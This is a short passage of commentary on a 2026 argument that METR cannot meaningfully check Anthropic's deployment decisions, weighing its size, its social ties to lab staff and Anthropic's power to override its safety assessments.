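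Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot fill this role because it is too small, it has social ties to AI companies' staff, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses these ties, and its criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that they have not made it uncritical. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can deploy a model even if METR says the safety argument is inadequate.
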